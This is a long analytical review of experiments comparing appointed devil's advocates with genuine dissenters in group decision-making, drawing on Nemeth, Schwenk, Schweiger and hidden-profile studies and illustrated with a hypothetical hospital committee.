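Nemeth measured creativity by combining the quality and quantity of the solutions, and the way they are combined can change who ranks as more creative. Suppose one participant offers five solutions that coders rate 3 out of 5, and another offers three solutions rated 4. Adding up the ratings puts the first ahead, 15 to 12, while averaging them puts the second ahead. Someone who wants many options may prefer the first participant, and someone who needs one good plan may prefer the second.

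Nemeth describes authentic dissent as the only condition in which people came up with more solutions, but all four conditions she describes include a critic. Comparing them can show that an authentic dissenter is more effective than an appointed one, but not that an appointed critic is useless.

Nemeth argues that the request makes dissent less effective partly because an advocate who was asked to object shows no courage by objecting. Another possibility is that once the experimenter has asked for objections, the other members may treat them as a step in the procedure and wait for them to end instead of considering them. If so, an advocate whose appointment nobody announced might do better. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because every advocate in it was appointed publicly.

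The second experiment used a different task and a different outcome, and the result again favoured the authentic dissenter. However, three of the compensation paper's four authors also wrote the paper reporting the second experiment, so the check came from largely the same team. The second experiment also counted solutions, whereas the first classified thoughts, so it did not retest the claim that a devil's advocate makes people more attached to their initial view, which only the compensation experiment supports.

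### From the experiments to the advice

The findings spread quickly, at least in business schools. Nemeth recalls that when she presented the compensation experiment at a Berkeley conference, Dorothy Leonard, a Harvard Business School professor, admitted she had recommended devil's advocacy to executives for years. Leonard then revised her teaching and her books, which was open-minded but a large change to make in response to a single experiment.

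Later summaries have tended to go beyond the results. For example, Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* reports that Nemeth's work indicates a devil's advocate is less persuasive than a true dissident. Neither experiment shows this, because the results Nemeth reports from the compensation experiment concern people's thoughts, and in the management experiment the researchers scored people's solutions.

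Ozan Varol's (2018) claim that the devil's advocate "doesn't work" is too broad. He cites research showing little meaningful difference in original thinking between groups with no dissenter and groups with an appointed one, and says that only genuine dissent increases the quantity and quality of solutions. His point about solutions matches what Nemeth reports. But a hospital committee might appoint a critic to catch an error in a vendor's estimate, and neither of Nemeth's experiments gave anyone an error to catch.

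Nemeth's experiments suggest that people considered both sides more evenly and found more solutions after hearing a dissenter they took to be sincere than after hearing an assigned devil's advocate. Before the Meeting's *Conviction by Proxy* makes the stronger claim that divergent thinking requires a minority view someone actually holds. But people who heard an advocate may still have done some divergent thinking, just less.

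Academic writers mostly state the conclusion more soberly but just as firmly. O'Connor and Nemeth hold that dissent should be authentic if it is to stimulate divergent thinking, and that role-playing is less effective. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* also treats it as established that natural dissent works better than contrived dissent. By contrast, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, start from the premise that "Devil's advocacy improves group decision-making". They develop a 26-item questionnaire to measure who tends to take up the role, and test it on 1,481 people across four studies. Both premises can be true if an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a real dissenter. Still, researchers who read only the first literature would give a manager the opposite advice from those who read only the second.

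*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a paper on software that argues with interaction designers, notes that people who play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for what they do not believe, so their counterarguments come out superficial or unpersuasive. This claim often appears alongside Nemeth's. It is plausible, and weak arguments may be the larger problem in ordinary meetings, but neither of her experiments could detect this effect. Her scripts gave every critic equally good arguments, so any gap she found would be in addition to any gap caused by weaker arguments.

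### No live discussion and no right answer

The control that makes the experiments clean also removes most of what happens in a meeting. In the compensation case, participants who disagreed with B could not get a reply to their specific points, because the program had already fixed what B would say next. A live critic can drop an objection that someone has refuted, press one that nobody has answered, or ask a colleague to check a figure. This might help an appointed critic, who could follow up on weak replies and so undo some of her colleagues' bolstering. It might equally help an authentic dissenter, who has more reason to keep going. But a live discussion might also hurt the authentic dissenter, since colleagues who are annoyed with her can interrupt her, and the partitions and the computer protected B from that.

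Neither task had a correct answer. There is no true price for somebody's pain and suffering, so a participant who moved from $100,000 towards B's figure did not become more accurate. In the management experiment, participants listed as many solutions as they could and did not have to choose one. The experiments measure ways of thinking that Nemeth expects to lead to good decisions, but that link is an assumption, since a group can weigh both sides evenly and still make a bad decision.

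Balance is also a better goal in some cases than in others. It suits a disputed injury claim, where reasonable people differ. If low compensation had plainly been right in the pretested case, the participants who kept defending it would have been the better judges, and the authentic dissenter would have worsened people's judgment by getting them to see both sides.

Neither experiment could measure how preparing criticism affects the critic, because B did not exist and the accomplice in the management experiment followed a script. They therefore could not detect benefits such as the more even-handed judgment that Greenwald found in students who expected to argue against their own opinion. Criticizing may also harm the critic. Popular Science describes a 2014 experiment in which Jamieson and his colleagues assigned people to give others negative feedback, and found that those who delivered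 it felt a threat to their own sense of belonging. That counts somewhat against the idea that an assignment shields the critic, though giving someone negative feedback is more personal than questioning a plan.

Finally, the participants were strangers with nothing at stake. In a workplace, people know whether a critic is careful, has been right before and understands the subject. They may learn much more from her record than from whether the chair appointed her. A known expert in data migration who plays devil's advocate on the records system might get a better hearing than a sincere newcomer. Nemeth's design excludes such knowledge to isolate the effect of the role, so the experiments can't show how the role compares with everything else that colleagues know about each other.

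### Replications

No published direct replication of either experiment appears to exist as of October 2026. Researchers still cite the management experiment, including in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a paper on software that supports people who disagree with more powerful colleagues. The closest later tests had real people discuss a decision with each other. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, for example, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had three-person groups divide money between two alternatives. Those tests address the same broad question but use other tasks and measure other outcomes, so they can neither confirm nor overturn Nemeth's results.

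Recent work with planted dissenters has not filled the gap. In *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, a 2026 pilot study, five volunteers and one trained confederate deliberated as a mock jury. If all five volunteers had given the same verdict before the confederate's turn, she voted the other way and gave reasons for a different reading of the evidence. She could later join the majority, because the aim was to introduce a dissenting view, not to win. If the volunteers were already divided, she followed her own preference. The study used only one kind of dissenter, one the other jurors had no reason to think had been appointed. Adding a second set of juries who knew that she was acting on instructions would make the study a test of Nemeth's comparison, with live discussion added.

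*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* cites an earlier study in which a devil's advocate built on a language model challenged teams doing a risk-prediction task. The study found that the advocate could improve the teams' decisions under the right conditions. Unlike Nemeth's tasks, this one had verifiable answers. But the study did not compare the software critic with a human dissenter, either sincere or appointed.

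A proper replication would not be expensive. In the compensation experiment, the experimenters wrote every message, so participants could not influence one another and each could take part alone at any computer. With three conditions, 192 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between any two conditions, and 300 would do the same for a difference of 0.4. Adding the sincere advocate from the management experiment as a fourth condition would raise the second total to 400. Researchers could choose the main outcome in advance, have coders rate the thoughts without knowing which condition each list came from, and publish the no-dissent figures next to the others. That comparison would show whether an appointed critic entrenches people in their views or merely fails to change them.

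## Schwenk's research: an assigned critic against no critic

Writers on devil's advocacy often cite the management researcher Charles Schwenk alongside Charlan Nemeth, who compared assigned critics with real dissenters. Schwenk instead compared assigned critics with the expert approach, in which managers receive one recommendation from their staff and no criticism of it, and with dialectical inquiry, in which they also receive a full counter-plan. Schwenk (1984) reviewed the field and laboratory research for the *Journal of Management Studies* and described a debate over whether devil's advocates are any use in top-level decisions.

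None of the experiments Schwenk published with Richard Cosier in 1980, Howard Thomas in 1983 and Joseph Valacich in 1995, or alone in 1984, had an authentic-dissent condition. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) names the usual three conditions, and in all three the experimenter arranges any disagreement. Nemeth complains in *Spirituality & Health* that people use devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry in the hope of copying the effects of dissent without the friction. Schwenk's experiments can show whether these techniques work better than having no critic, but not how they compare with authentic dissent.

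### Predicting from cues

Cosier and his colleagues tested the methods with a prediction task that psychologists call multiple-cue probability learning. A person sees a few facts about a company, the cues, and predicts a number. In these studies the cues were the current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts), inventory turnover (how quickly the company sells its stock) and the ratio of debt to equity. The number to predict was the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, which is the share price divided by annual earnings per share. In tasks of this kind the experimenter invents the rule that links them:

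P/E = a + b₁ × current ratio + b₂ × inventory turnover + b₃ × debt-to-equity + random error

Because of the random error, nobody can predict perfectly. The person never sees the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃, so she has to learn from a series of companies how much each cue matters.

Before she starts, she gets advice in one of three forms. Under the expert approach, she reads a report in which an expert claims, for example, that debt matters most. With devil's advocacy, she reads the same report and a critique of its assumptions. With dialectical inquiry, she reads the same report and a rival report built on opposite assumptions. Her score depends on how close her predictions come to the true numbers, so unlike Nemeth's tasks, this one has right answers.

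The experimenter also decides whether the expert is right, and that choice can settle which method wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expert thinks each extra unit of debt lowers the P/E by 10 points, while the rival report puts the effect at zero. One person follows the expert. Another reads the critique, which offers no figure of its own, and cautiously halves the expert's estimate to 5. A third adopts the rival report's zero. Their errors, in points, depend on the truth:

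| True effect of debt | Follows the expert (10) | Halves the estimate after the critique (5) | Adopts the rival report (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 points | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 points | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Average, if all three are equally likely | 5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The person who read the critique does best on average, although nobody gave her a better figure. But if the expert is right 80% of the time and each of the other two cases has a 10% chance, the average errors become 1.5, 4.5 and 8.5, and the critique does harm. When the other two cases are equally likely, halving the estimate helps only if the expert is right less than half the time.

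A careful reader would not halve every estimate that was criticised, and feedback on her predictions would gradually teach her whom to trust. Still, criticism would tend to help if the experimenter wrote mostly bad expert reports, and it might hurt if most of the reports were good. A chair applying such results has to ask how often her own experts are wrong.

Cosier (1980), in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in three decision contexts and found no significant difference between them overall. How well dialectical inquiry worked seemed to depend on the context, as in the example. The order in which people met the contexts also mattered. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, also saw signs that the order of presentation affected results.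 They thought this, together with the inconsistent findings of earlier work, raised serious questions about how researchers had put the two methods into practice.

Order can matter because people learn. Someone who has just discovered that one expert was unreliable will probably read the next report more sceptically, whichever method the experimenter is testing. Part of the critic's apparent effect may then come from that earlier experience.

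### Recommending a strategy

*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* (Schwenk, 1984) reports an experiment based on a business case, a task in which people read about a company, think of strategies it could follow and recommend one or more. This is closer to most strategic decisions than forecasting one number from three others.

1. Participants received a case describing a company.
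2. Some received an expert's analysis, others an analysis with a devil's advocate's critique, and others an analysis with a counter-plan.
3. Within each of these groups, some read the material and others watched it on videotape.
4. A separate control group worked without any of the three aids.
5. Participants then produced alternative strategies and recommendations for the company.

The control group is the most useful part of this design because it shows whether the expert approach itself helps or hurts. Suppose judges score the recommendations out of 10, and people with only the expert's analysis average 5 while people who also read a critique average 6. If the control group averages 4, the expert helped and the critic helped further. If it averages 6, the expert's analysis made the recommendations worse and the critic undid the damage, so the company would have done as well with neither.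 Without the control group, the study would show the same one-point advantage for the critique in either case.

Schwenk and Thomas (1983), in *Effects of Conflicting Analyses on Managerial Decision Making*, gave managers a case to solve and scored their solutions by expected profit, the average of the possible profits and losses weighted by their probabilities. Managers who received conflicting analyses of the case reached solutions with higher expected profits than managers who received a single analysis.

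That is evidence about decision quality, and it fits the view of Mason, Mitroff and Cosier that criticism helps through its content. The managers had two analyses that disagreed, and did not need to wonder whether a colleague meant what she said. But two analyses usually contain more information than one, which might have helped even if they had agreed. A condition with two agreeing analyses would separate the effect of conflict from the effect of having more information.

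### Pooling the experiments

By the late 1980s researchers disagreed about what these experiments showed. Cosier's laboratory work favoured devil's advocacy or found no difference, while Mitroff and his colleagues pointed to their experience of dialectical inquiry in companies. Schwenk (1989), in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, statistically pooled a set of strategy studies to resolve a dispute over them, and reached different conclusions from an earlier review of the same studies.

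Meta-analysis can overturn a review in this way because it combines the sizes of the differences, whereas a traditional reviewer often counts how many studies reached significance. Suppose four experiments each put 20 people in each condition, and in each one the people with a devil's advocate do better by 0.4 standard deviations. With samples that small, a difference must be about 0.64 standard deviations to pass the usual 5% test, so a reviewer who counts will find no significant results. The standard error is √(2/20), or about 0.32, for each experiment, but √(2/80), or about 0.16, for the average of all four. The average difference of 0.4 is two and a half times that, which is fairly strong evidence that the advocate helped.

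People who favour appointing a critic usually cite Schwenk's second meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990). He concluded that devil's advocacy was more effective than the expert approach, but his findings on dialectical inquiry were less clear. Five years later, he and Valacich went further and wrote that past research had found both techniques better than approaches without conflict.

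Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the fifty years after Mason's first paper on dialectical inquiry. The experiments, mostly run with groups of students, favoured devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, run with practising managers, supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad adds that leaders took part in the field studies but not in the experiments, and that results depended on whether participants were active or passive in the conflict.

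One possible reason for the split is that the quality of a counter-plan depends on who writes it. Managers who have run a business for years may be able to build a credible alternative to its strategy, while students who have just read a ten-page case about the company may find it easier to criticize the strategy than to write an alternative. If so, a hospital committee of experienced staff might gain more from a second plan than the experiments suggest.

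Pooling also hides important differences between studies. A standardised difference puts errors in P/E forecasts on the same scale as judges' ratings of strategies, but the two measure different kinds of success. And if many experimenters gave their participants a flawed expert report, the average will show how useful a critic is when the expert is wrong, however many studies it includes.

### Groups that criticise their own plans

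In many of these experiments, a person worked alone with material a researcher had prepared. David Schweiger and William Sandberg led a second line of work, in which groups generated the plan and the criticism themselves and a consensus condition replaced the expert approach. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) reports the best-known comparison.

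In this form of devil's advocacy, the group splits in two. One half writes down its assumptions and a recommendation. The other half criticises them, and the first half revises until both can accept the result. Dialectical inquiry also splits the group, but the second half writes opposing assumptions and its own recommendation, and the two halves debate before settling on a joint plan. In the consensus condition, the group stays together and discusses the case until it agrees.

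Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision.

Members of a consensus group may still disagree for their own reasons and say so. The comparison therefore sets an assigned procedure against whatever sincere disagreement comes up in ordinary discussion, and the procedure did better. That is a stronger result for devil's advocacy than beating a lone expert's report. But nobody arranged for the consensus groups to include a determined dissenter, and many of them may have had none.

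Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to study why the conflict methods worked, and concluded that these methods make better use of what each member can do. They compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not.

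The average member is a modest standard for judging a group. Suppose four people working alone would write recommendations that judges rate 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. A group that scores 5.5 has beaten its average of 4.5, but it would have done better to leave the decision to its best member. A committee seldom knows in advance who that is.

Students might also take criticism more easily than people with careers to think about. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) followed fast-advancing middle managers over more than one decision. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, and groups improved and became quicker with practice. But the managers were still working in a laboratory, on a case whose outcome would not affect them.

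Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, included the expert approach again and tested all three methods both in person and by computer. Groups with a devil's advocate developed and considered more alternatives than the dialectical inquiry and expert groups, and chose better recommendations. In 1986, by contrast, dialectical inquiry had done better than devil's advocacy on assumptions.

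The critic's value may also depend on who is in the group. Stone and colleagues formed groups of people with similar cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue from several sides and connect them. Although devil's advocacy led to better assumptions on average, devil's advocacy groups with low-complexity members wrote worse recommendations than any other groups and shared the discussion less equally.

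The 25 groups were spread over four combinations of method and complexity, so each combination had only about six, and one or two unusual groups could have produced that result. Both methods involved assigned conflict, so the study also cannot show whether the low-complexity groups would have done better with no critic. Still, the result is a reasonable warning that criticizing a plan and building a better one take different skills, and that a group with only the first may end up with a weaker plan than it started with.

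### The cost in satisfaction

Lower satisfaction can cancel out the benefit of a better plan. Suppose the hospital's committee could choose a system worth 7 out of 10 after a hard argument, or one worth 6 after a friendly discussion. If resentful staff use 70% of the better system's features and willing staff use 90% of the other's, the hospital gets 4.9 from the first and 5.4 from the second. Staff would have to use more than 77% of the better system for the hard argument to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but groups in the 1986 experiment did end up with better plans that their members were less ready to accept. Members' satisfaction would matter much less for an investment that two people can carry out by themselves.

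*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments, one with final-year undergraduate business students and one with experienced managers, in which participants planned for a company in a business game. Contrary to the earlier experiments, participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with devil's advocacy or consensus. Dialectical inquiry also left their companies in a better long-term position than the other two methods did.

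The task may explain part of this. In a business game, a team sees how its decisions affect its company, so arguing over strategy can feel more useful than arguing over a written case. People may also mind the argument less when both sides have a plan to defend. In devil's advocacy, half the group proposes a plan and the other half only objects, so only the first half can have its plan rejected.

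The clearest contrary evidence on performance comes from Schwenk's own work. *Effects of Consensus and Devil's Advocacy on Strategic Decision-Making*, which he published with Cosier in 1993, found that groups with high consensus generally performed better. If agreement were a sign of bad thinking, as some might conclude from the earlier experiments, those groups should have performed worse.

The results conflict less than they seem to because "consensus" has two meanings here. Schweiger's consensus condition is a way of running a meeting, while high consensus refers to how much a group agrees. A group can use devil's advocacy and finish in full agreement, and a group told to seek consensus can fail to reach it. Groups may also agree because the evidence clearly favors one option, and those groups will tend to be right. If all five members of the hospital committee prefer a vendor because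 it is plainly the best, their agreement is a good sign, and criticism will take an afternoon without improving the choice.

Even so, the 1993 result counts against the simple rule that more conflict means better decisions. A strategy often needs several people to act consistently with it, and members who still disagree may work against each other. An assigned critic who improves the plan but leaves the group divided could lower the group's overall performance. Experiments that end when the group hands in its recommendation don't measure this effect.

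### Why both findings can be true

Schwenk's conclusion that an assigned critic beats no critic is compatible with Nemeth's finding that a real dissenter beats an assigned one. Suppose groups average 5 out of 10 with no critic, 6 with an assigned critic and 7 with a real dissenter. Schwenk would recommend devil's advocacy because 6 is better than 5, while Nemeth would warn against it because 6 is worse than 7.

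The two sets of studies do not support that ranking, however, because they measured different outcomes. Schwenk and the researchers around him mostly scored decisions, while Nemeth scored thoughts and solutions. A real dissenter might prompt more original thinking than an assigned critic and still not improve the decision. In that case, a chair who cannot find a real dissenter would lose little by appointing a critic.

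Another difference is that participants under the expert approach judge a report somebody else wrote, often before they have formed a view of their own, while Nemeth's participants in the compensation experiment had already chosen a figure when the critic attacked it. People can hardly bolster a position they have not yet taken, so the entrenchment that Nemeth reports had little chance to occur in Schwenk's design.

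It could therefore matter when the hospital's chair appoints a critic. After twenty minutes all five members have committed to a vendor, so a critic would be attacking their own judgment. If the chair had asked the head of pharmacy to criticise the staff's comparison of vendors before anyone had stated a preference, the meeting would have been closer to the ones in which Schwenk found a benefit.

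Schweiger's groups complicate that advice, because half of each devil's advocacy group attacked a plan the other half had written, and these groups still did better than those that sought consensus. Unlike Nemeth's scripted advocate, their critics had to be satisfied with the plan before the group could finish. People who must revise their plan until the critic accepts it have a reason to deal with her objections, even if they know she is playing a part. The chair could copy this rule by holding the vote only after the head of pharmacy agrees the committee has answered her points.

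This research doesn't show how much is lost by appointing a critic when a real one is available. To measure that, researchers need to vary authentic and assigned dissent in one experiment and compare them on the same outcome, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did with 201 employees and managers.

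## Experiments with live groups: where the two were compared directly

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, varied real disagreement and devil's advocacy in one experiment. They first asked 201 employees and managers which alternative each preferred, then used the answers to form groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same alternative. In the others, one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and some did not, which gives four combinations:

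| | No appointed critic | Appointed critic |
|---|---|---|
| **All three agree beforehand** | No dissent of either kind | A critic who attacks a view she shares |
| **One disagrees beforehand** | Authentic dissent | Authentic dissent plus an appointed critic |

The outcome measured was confirmatory information search. Suppose the hospital's committee can choose five of ten articles about its preferred vendor, half of them favourable and half critical. Its bias is the number of favourable articles it picks minus the number of critical ones. Picking four favourable articles and one critical article gives a bias of three, while picking three and two gives a bias of one, which is as balanced as five articles allow.

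Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their research on groups of two to seven people, report that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, but by less than real disagreement does. On this measure, Schwenk and Nemeth could both be right, since an appointed critic is better than no dissent and a real dissenter is better still.

Nemeth's dissenters and advocates shared a script, whereas the dissenters in the 2002 experiment spoke for themselves. They may have had better arguments than an advocate who had to invent hers, pressed them for longer, or made it obvious that a reasonable colleague could disagree. The result therefore can't show that sincerity was what helped. The 2002 comparison is arguably more useful to someone chairing a meeting, though, because real dissenters and appointed critics do bring different arguments.

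The experiment is also limited by its size of 67 groups. If these were divided evenly, each main comparison set about 33 groups against 34 and had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The benefit of an appointed critic would have had to differ between the two kinds of group by about 1.4 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. The experiment could therefore easily have missed any interaction between the two remedies that wasn't very large.

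### Why confidence matters

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey identified confidence as an important mediator, a variable through which at least part of an effect occurs. When members of a group agree, they become surer of their choice and see less reason to read the case against it.

Three earlier experiments, published by Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues in 2000, support this account. The more members had chosen the same alternative before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting that alternative. The second experiment repeated the result with managers. The third compared the information each group chose with what its members had requested individually. Groups that agreed were more biased than their members' requests predicted, and groups that disagreed were less biased. Higher commitment and confidence in the groups that agreed accounted for the difference.

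This suggests why an appointed critic might achieve less than a real one. When the head of pharmacy objects because the chair asked her to, the other four can still assume that all five of them prefer the vendor. If she actually disagrees, only four do, which is itself a reason to be less sure.

Showing that confidence causes the bias is harder than showing that the two go together, because a group might become confident from reading only favourable articles.

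Asking a confident group to be thorough may not prevent a biased search for information. *Biased information search in homogeneous groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) studied whether like-minded groups adapt their search to the task they expect. Highly confident groups showed a strong confirmation bias whatever task they expected. If a chair warns a like-minded, highly confident committee that the hospital's board will ask about a vendor's weaknesses, the committee may still read mostly about the vendor's strengths.

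### When a project is failing

The 2002 experiment was about what groups read. Greitemeyer and colleagues used the same four combinations to study escalation of commitment, which is persisting with a losing course of action or putting more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed three-person groups whose members either agreed or disagreed, and assigned one member of some groups to play devil's advocate. Each group made a series of decisions so the researchers could see whether it kept backing the losing alternative.

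Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an appointed critic. This suggests that neither was enough alone, and it complicates the advice not to appoint a devil's advocate when someone already disagrees. In Nemeth's management experiment, a sincere dissenter lost her advantage when she was asked to play devil's advocate. But in a group of three, the advocate and the dissenter can be different people. If a member of the majority has to argue against the plan, the dissenter gains an ally and the majority has to do some of the criticising itself.

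Another possible explanation is that the dissenter provides reasons against the plan and the formal role makes the other two members spend some time on them. Without that role, they can outvote her at every decision without ever answering her. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and no other experiment described here has shown that an appointed critic and a real dissenter work better together than apart.

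Less escalation is also not always better, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss how rational escalation is. Suppose the hospital has spent $2 million on a disappointing records system. Finishing it would cost another $1 million and produce a system worth $1.5 million, a gain of $0.5 million from here. Replacing it would cost $2 million and produce one worth $2.2 million, a gain of $0.2 million. The hospital should therefore finish the first system, even though buying it was a mistake. A critic who talked the committee out of the project would have reduced escalation but cost the hospital $0.3 million.

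### A decision with a right answer

A group can read widely or abandon a project and still make a bad decision. To test the quality of decisions, researchers need a task with a known answer, such as a hidden profile.

Suppose a subcommittee of three is choosing between vendors A and B. A has four merits and B has six, all equally important. All three members know A's four merits, but each knows only two of B's, and no two members know the same ones. B is better, but A looks better to each member, by four merits to two.

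In discussion they will probably share only some of what they know. Suppose each member mentions each merit she knows with probability p. One of A's merits comes up unless all three members leave it out, while one of B's comes up only if the single person who knows it mentions it:

Chance that a merit of A comes up = 1 − (1 − p)³

Chance that a merit of B comes up = p

Suppose p is the chance that a member mentions a given fact she knows. If p is 0.4, a fact that everybody knows has a 78% chance of coming up and a fact that only one member knows has a 40% chance, so the group spends most of its time on what everybody already knew. Each member starts with two of B's merits and can learn the other four from her colleagues, so after the discussion she knows 2 + 4p of them on average. That is 3.6 if p is 0.4, which leaves A looking better, and 4.8 if p is 0.7, which is enough for B to look better.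 The group tends to find the right answer only if members share more than half of what they know.

People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and here everyone prefers A. That lowers p for the facts in favour of B, which are the ones the group needs. An appointed critic who only attacks A may not help, because she would have to discredit more than two of A's four merits before a colleague who knew of two merits in B preferred B. Asking what anyone knows in favour of B would help more.

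Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. When every member had all the information, 83% of their groups chose the best option, but in the hidden-profile conditions 18% did. They expected disagreement to help, so in some four-person groups they gave two members information favouring one wrong option and the other two information favouring another. These groups did no better, choosing correctly 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups in which everyone's information favoured the same wrong option.

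One possible reason is that the information often did not produce the preferences Stasser and Titus intended. In a 2002 experiment by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, half of the three-person groups whose members all preferred different options found the answer, compared with 5% of groups with a lone dissenter and none of those that agreed. But there were only three options, so when all three members preferred different ones, one of them was always right. The experiment therefore could not show whether disagreement helps when everybody is wrong.

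### Does disagreement help when everyone is wrong?

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, avoided both problems by using four options and forming groups according to what people actually preferred. Participants chose a long-distance pilot for an airline from four candidates, each with ten attributes. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. Each participant saw only six attributes per candidate: three good and three bad for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

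When the researchers tested the material in advance, 62 of 71 students given all the information chose C, compared with 9 of 83 given only one member's share.

In the experiment itself, students spent 25 minutes studying and memorising their own sheets, stated a preference, and gave the sheets back. The researchers told the groups that some information was unique to each member and that one candidate was clearly the best. Groups had to decide unanimously, and those that chose correctly entered a raffle for music vouchers. Technical problems with the videotapes removed 14 of the original 149 groups, leaving 135:

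| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagree, and nobody prefers the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagree, and one prefers the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement seemed to help even when nobody was right, as Nemeth would expect, but this is the least secure of the results. The researchers' chi-square test gave a 4.4% probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. Fisher's exact test, a common alternative for small counts, gives about 6.5% on the same numbers, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Two more successes among the groups that agreed would have made the difference much less convincing.

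The benefit of having a member who already favoured the right candidate, C, is much better established (p ≈ 0.001). But participants formed their own preferences, so the researchers could not assign people to favour C. Those who saw C's strengths on partial information may have judged candidates more carefully than others, which could have helped their groups apart from any effect of their disagreement.

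The amount of disagreement made no difference to how often groups chose correctly. Groups with a lone dissenter did so in 20 of 46 cases, and groups with three different preferences in 18 of 42. At least on this task, a committee would get as much from one person who disagrees as from a three-way split.

The videotapes help explain why disagreement worked. Groups with dissent mentioned 71% of the available information and talked for about 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed mentioned 54% and talked for 15 minutes. One group that agreed exchanged no information, because its members told each other whom they preferred, found they had the same preference, and chose him.

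Dissenting groups also repeated facts more evenly, while groups that agreed returned more often to information that everyone had or that supported the speaker's own preference. But longer, more thorough discussion explained more of the benefit than this reduction in bias did. People who disagreed kept talking, so they eventually discussed candidate C, and the more they said about him, the more likely they were to choose him.

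That mechanism does not obviously depend on sincerity. If an appointed critic kept a group talking for another ten minutes, and her colleagues used the time to share facts, she might do as much good as a sincere dissenter who was wrong. But people may not argue for as long with someone whose objections they don't have to resolve. These groups had to decide unanimously, so a sincere dissenter could hold up the decision, while an appointed critic who privately agreed with the others would have had no reason to.

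### An appointed critic on a hidden profile

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested whether a devil's advocate could help groups whose members held different information. They believed they were the first to do so. Their groups worked on a murder mystery that Stasser had devised, in which members had to combine clues to identify the culprit. Some groups discussed it freely, and in others one member played devil's advocate.

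The groups with an advocate made better decisions but had more affective conflict, which is personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. The researchers warned that this friction could make a solution harder to put into practice, and they recommended the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. Such teams presumably need an appointed critic less than most, which limits the technique's use considerably.

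The result adds to Schwenk's evidence that an appointed critic is better than none, and it comes from a task with a known answer. It does not contradict the pilot experiment, which had no appointed critic. Several things may explain why the advocate helped more than one might have expected in a group whose members all shared the same mistaken view.

One is what the researchers asked the advocate to do. Roberto (2012) writes in *Devil's Advocates* that they told the advocate to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently, which goes beyond attacking the favoured option. In the vendor example, it would include asking what anybody knew in favour of B. Roberto adds that in his other research, advocates did better when they got people to explore new options than when they only found fault with existing ones. He and his colleagues did not observe the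 advocates in this experiment, though, so they can't tell which of these the advocates did.

The task may have mattered as well. A murder has a culprit, and a single clue can clear a suspect. When an advocate asks what rules out the gardener, someone may remember that he was elsewhere. Choosing a pilot means weighing many moderate strengths and weaknesses, so one recalled fact seldom decides it. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, which reports an earlier murder-mystery experiment, argues that groups may overlook less of their members' unshared information if they believe the task has a demonstrably correct answer. The hospital's choice is more like choosing a pilot, and nobody will tell its committee that a correct answer exists.

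The experiments also differ in the strength of the hidden profile. Waddell and colleagues note that similar experiments suggest the benefit of an appointed critic may shrink when the information people start with points more strongly towards the wrong answer. If so, the critic would help least when the group was most likely to choose wrongly.

Some of Waddell's groups may also have contained real disagreement. The pilot researchers sorted people by their preferences, so they knew which groups started out unanimous. If two members of a murder-mystery group privately suspected different people, an advocate may have given them a chance to say so, and part of the advocate's apparent effect would have come from their existing disagreement. Testing this would take a hidden profile with the same four combinations as the 2002 experiment, so that researchers could compare an appointed critic with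 a real dissenter on whether the group got the answer right.

### Permission to criticise

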